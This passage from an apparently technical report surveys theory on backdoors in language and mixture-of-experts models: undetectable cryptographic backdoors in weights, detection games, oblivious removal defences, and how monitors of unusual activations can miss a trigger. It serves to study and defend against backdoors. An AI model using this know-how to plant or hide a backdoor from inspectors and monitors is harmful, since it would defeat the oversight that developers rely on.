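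*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a weaker result for transformer language models. It builds cryptographic functions into a model's weights so that no efficient inspector could set off the backdoor, even with full access to those weights. The inspector might still be able to tell that the model had been altered.

### Recognising a triggering input

A monitor has an easier task than an inspector who must judge a whole model, because it has a particular input to examine. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game:

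1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from some class, such as all decision trees of a certain size. The function answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class, which must differ from $f$ on the trigger but on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

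The defender sees the function's full description but doesn't get the other function for comparison. The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it could pick two functions that look equally natural, and nothing would mark one of them as the original.

A defender with unlimited computing time can nearly always win if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$, but no defender can be sure of winning otherwise. Here $d$ is the class's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility equal to the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way.

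The defender's winning strategy is to learn a new function from the suspect function's outputs. Suppose $d$ is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million. The defender labels about 200,000 random inputs with the suspect function and uses them to predict the output on the input being tested. Such a sample has at most an 18% chance of containing an affected input. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the majority prediction differs from the suspect function's output, the input is probably the trigger. With enough repetitions, the proof's bound on the failure rate is about 1.5%.

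In general this strategy takes exponential time, but it is efficient for any class of functions that a program can learn efficiently from examples. For other classes, an efficient defence may or may not exist.

Defence can be much faster than learning for decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input and gives its answer at the end of a branch. Suppose all inputs are equally likely, the tree has 1,000 branches, and the backdoor affects at most one input in $2^{60}$. The branches that the trigger follows in the original and backdoored trees must then contain at least 60 questions between them, or the two trees would disagree on more inputs than that. At least one of these branches therefore has 30 or more questions. A random input reaches such a long branch in the original tree less than once in a million times, so the long branch is almost certainly in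 the backdoored tree. The defender can therefore detect the trigger just by counting the questions the input passes through.

Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and strong obfuscation exist, the class of all polynomial-size circuits (networks of simple logical operations) has no efficient defence. In the proof, the attacker starts with an obfuscated function whose answers look random and changes its answer only on the trigger. Even when given the trigger, the defender can do hardly better than guess. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient monitor can work for every neural network.

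But this attacker also chose the original function and made it unreadable from the start, so the proof does not cover a backdoor added to an ordinary public model. It is also unknown whether an efficient defence exists for shallower circuits.

One example in the paper is relevant to monitors that look for unusual activations. It gives two logical formulas, one of them backdoored, with $n$ yes-or-no variables. Their outputs differ on exactly one of the $2^n$ possible inputs, which is the trigger. With 30 variables, that is about one input in a billion. Yet on ordinary inputs, every operation in the backdoored formula receives each possible combination of values at least an eighth of the time. A monitor that checked each operation separately would therefore detect nothing rare when the trigger arrived.

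### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender might be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) likens this to washing your hands without knowing whether there are germs on them, a comparison it credits to Or Zamir. To get the answer for a given input, the defender runs the suspect model on other inputs and works out the answer from its outputs.

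Suppose the correct answers lie close to a linear function, and an attacker has chosen an input $x^*$ on which the model is wrong. The defender picks two random points on a line through $x^*$, each of which looks on its own like an ordinary random input. If the model answers 14 at distance 2 from $x^*$ and 16 at distance 3 on the same side, the line through those answers gives 10 at $x^*$. The defender never runs the model on $x^*$ itself, where it might answer 50. Repeating this with new points and taking the median of the estimates protects against the occasional point where the model is wrong.

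The method needs no correctly labelled examples, and the number of questions it requires doesn't grow with the number of input dimensions. But small errors in the model's ordinary answers can grow roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions. If the noise in the correct answers is harmless, a refined version reduces this growth to roughly the number of dimensions raised to the power 0.9. With 1,000 dimensions and ignoring constants, errors would grow by a factor of about 500 instead of 1,000.

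A similar method works for polynomials, but the error grows much more. For a degree-2 polynomial in 1,000 dimensions, the growth factor in the theorem is about 16 million, up to a constant. Another method rebuilds a complete clean model when the correct answers depend mainly on a few strong patterns, as in shallow decision trees.

None of these methods assumes anything about how the attacker built the backdoor. The defender can check that the model is accurate on average by testing it on a random sample, but has to assume that the correct answers have a simple mathematical form and that the inputs follow a known distribution. Nobody knows of such a form for answers to questions in ordinary language, so these theorems can't yet be used to clean a language model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

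A simpler remedy in the 2022 paper is to run the model on several copies of the input, each with random noise added, and average the outputs. This works only if the correct answers change smoothly with the input and the noise is larger than the attacker's change. An attacker who knows the noise level can make a larger change, or corrupt the model's answers for all inputs near a chosen one.

### What carries over to a frozen expert

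None of these theorems is about mixture-of-experts models, so applying them to a frozen expert means checking whether their premises hold.

The results about hidden weights don't fit donated experts well. They require a layer of random numbers that training never changes, and a donated expert usually starts from a public base model whose weights the supplier didn't choose. The supplier can choose the random seed for fine-tuning, but no theorem above shows how to hide a backdoor that way. An expert trained from scratch does start from random weights, but training then changes them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether their backdoor in the weights could survive such training.

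The signature construction fits a standalone expert better. The supplier controls the whole donor model, so in principle they could build in a signature check and still pass every efficient test of the model's outputs. They control much less of the assembled model. A common signature length is 512 bits, which takes at least 35 tokens to encode with a vocabulary of 32,000. A feed-forward network processes one token's vector at a time, so attention has to combine the information from those tokens. If the developer uses the base model's attention, as in FlexOlmo, the supplier is limited to whatever information that attention passes on.

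The router also makes the attack harder. A signature check fails if a single bit is wrong, and its parts may be spread over several layers. If the check needs the poisoned expert in ten layers, and each router independently selects that expert 90% of the time, all ten select it only 35% of the time. Even then, another expert's output is mixed in. An attacker could build in some tolerance for errors, but would struggle to make the check reliable without control of the router.

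The router can stop a backdoor from working, but it can't expose one whose weights are undetectable. Assembling a model is efficient, so if putting the expert into a mixture and testing the result revealed the backdoor, those steps together would be an efficient detector for the expert's weights, which would contradict the theorem.

The guarantee about outputs doesn't carry over in the same way, because it covers only the donor's final answers, not its internal vectors. In a mixture, those vectors reach new routers and mix with other experts' outputs, so traces of the signature check could change the answers to ordinary prompts.

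If the supplier claims to have changed nothing, comparing the model with a clean reference exposes any alteration, even if its purpose is well hidden. If the supplier claims to have fine-tuned a public model, the comparison shows which weights changed, but the theorems here don't establish whether an attacker can make such changes look exactly like honest fine-tuning.

The monitor's task would also be trivial if it had the exact model that honest training would have produced, because it could compare that model's answers with the expert's. But a developer who had the honest model would simply use it. The base model can't serve as the reference, because a specialist is supposed to answer differently.

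Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest having the supplier prove cryptographically that they followed the agreed training program, using random numbers they couldn't manipulate. This would block the backdoor the researchers construct by tampering only with random numbers. It wouldn't protect a developer who accepts experts trained on private data, because the supplier could run the right program on poisoned examples.

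The theory is most worrying when the suspect originally developed the whole model, because they control every weight, the router and the random numbers, and nobody else has a clean version.

### Why detectors can still catch known attacks

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions, and that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must accept the risk. This is true for a detector that has to work against every attacker, but it doesn't mean that every backdoor is well hidden. They themselves think that attacks that poison the training data probably wouldn't meet their definition of undetectable, because existing methods can find statistical traces of them.

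The attacks on mixture-of-experts models in earlier sections all rely on training, and none has been proven undetectable. Several detectors missed Wang and colleagues' backdoor, but the size of the experts' outputs distinguished one backdoored Mixtral from a clean one fairly well. No theorem rules out a better method that would catch that attack.

The theorems also describe what happens as keys and networks grow, so they imply little about a network of a particular size. A detector that takes $n^{10}$ steps counts as efficient but is useless in practice. An exponential search may still be quick if the attacker chose a short key. A real attacker would need to choose a key long enough to be safe and fit the construction into a model that still does its advertised job.

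Suppose nine in ten backdoors are planted with published methods and a detector catches 80% of those. It then catches at least 72% of all backdoors, even if it misses every one planted with an unpublished method. That figure would fall if attackers learned which detector was in use and switched methods, and tests on known attacks can't show by how much.
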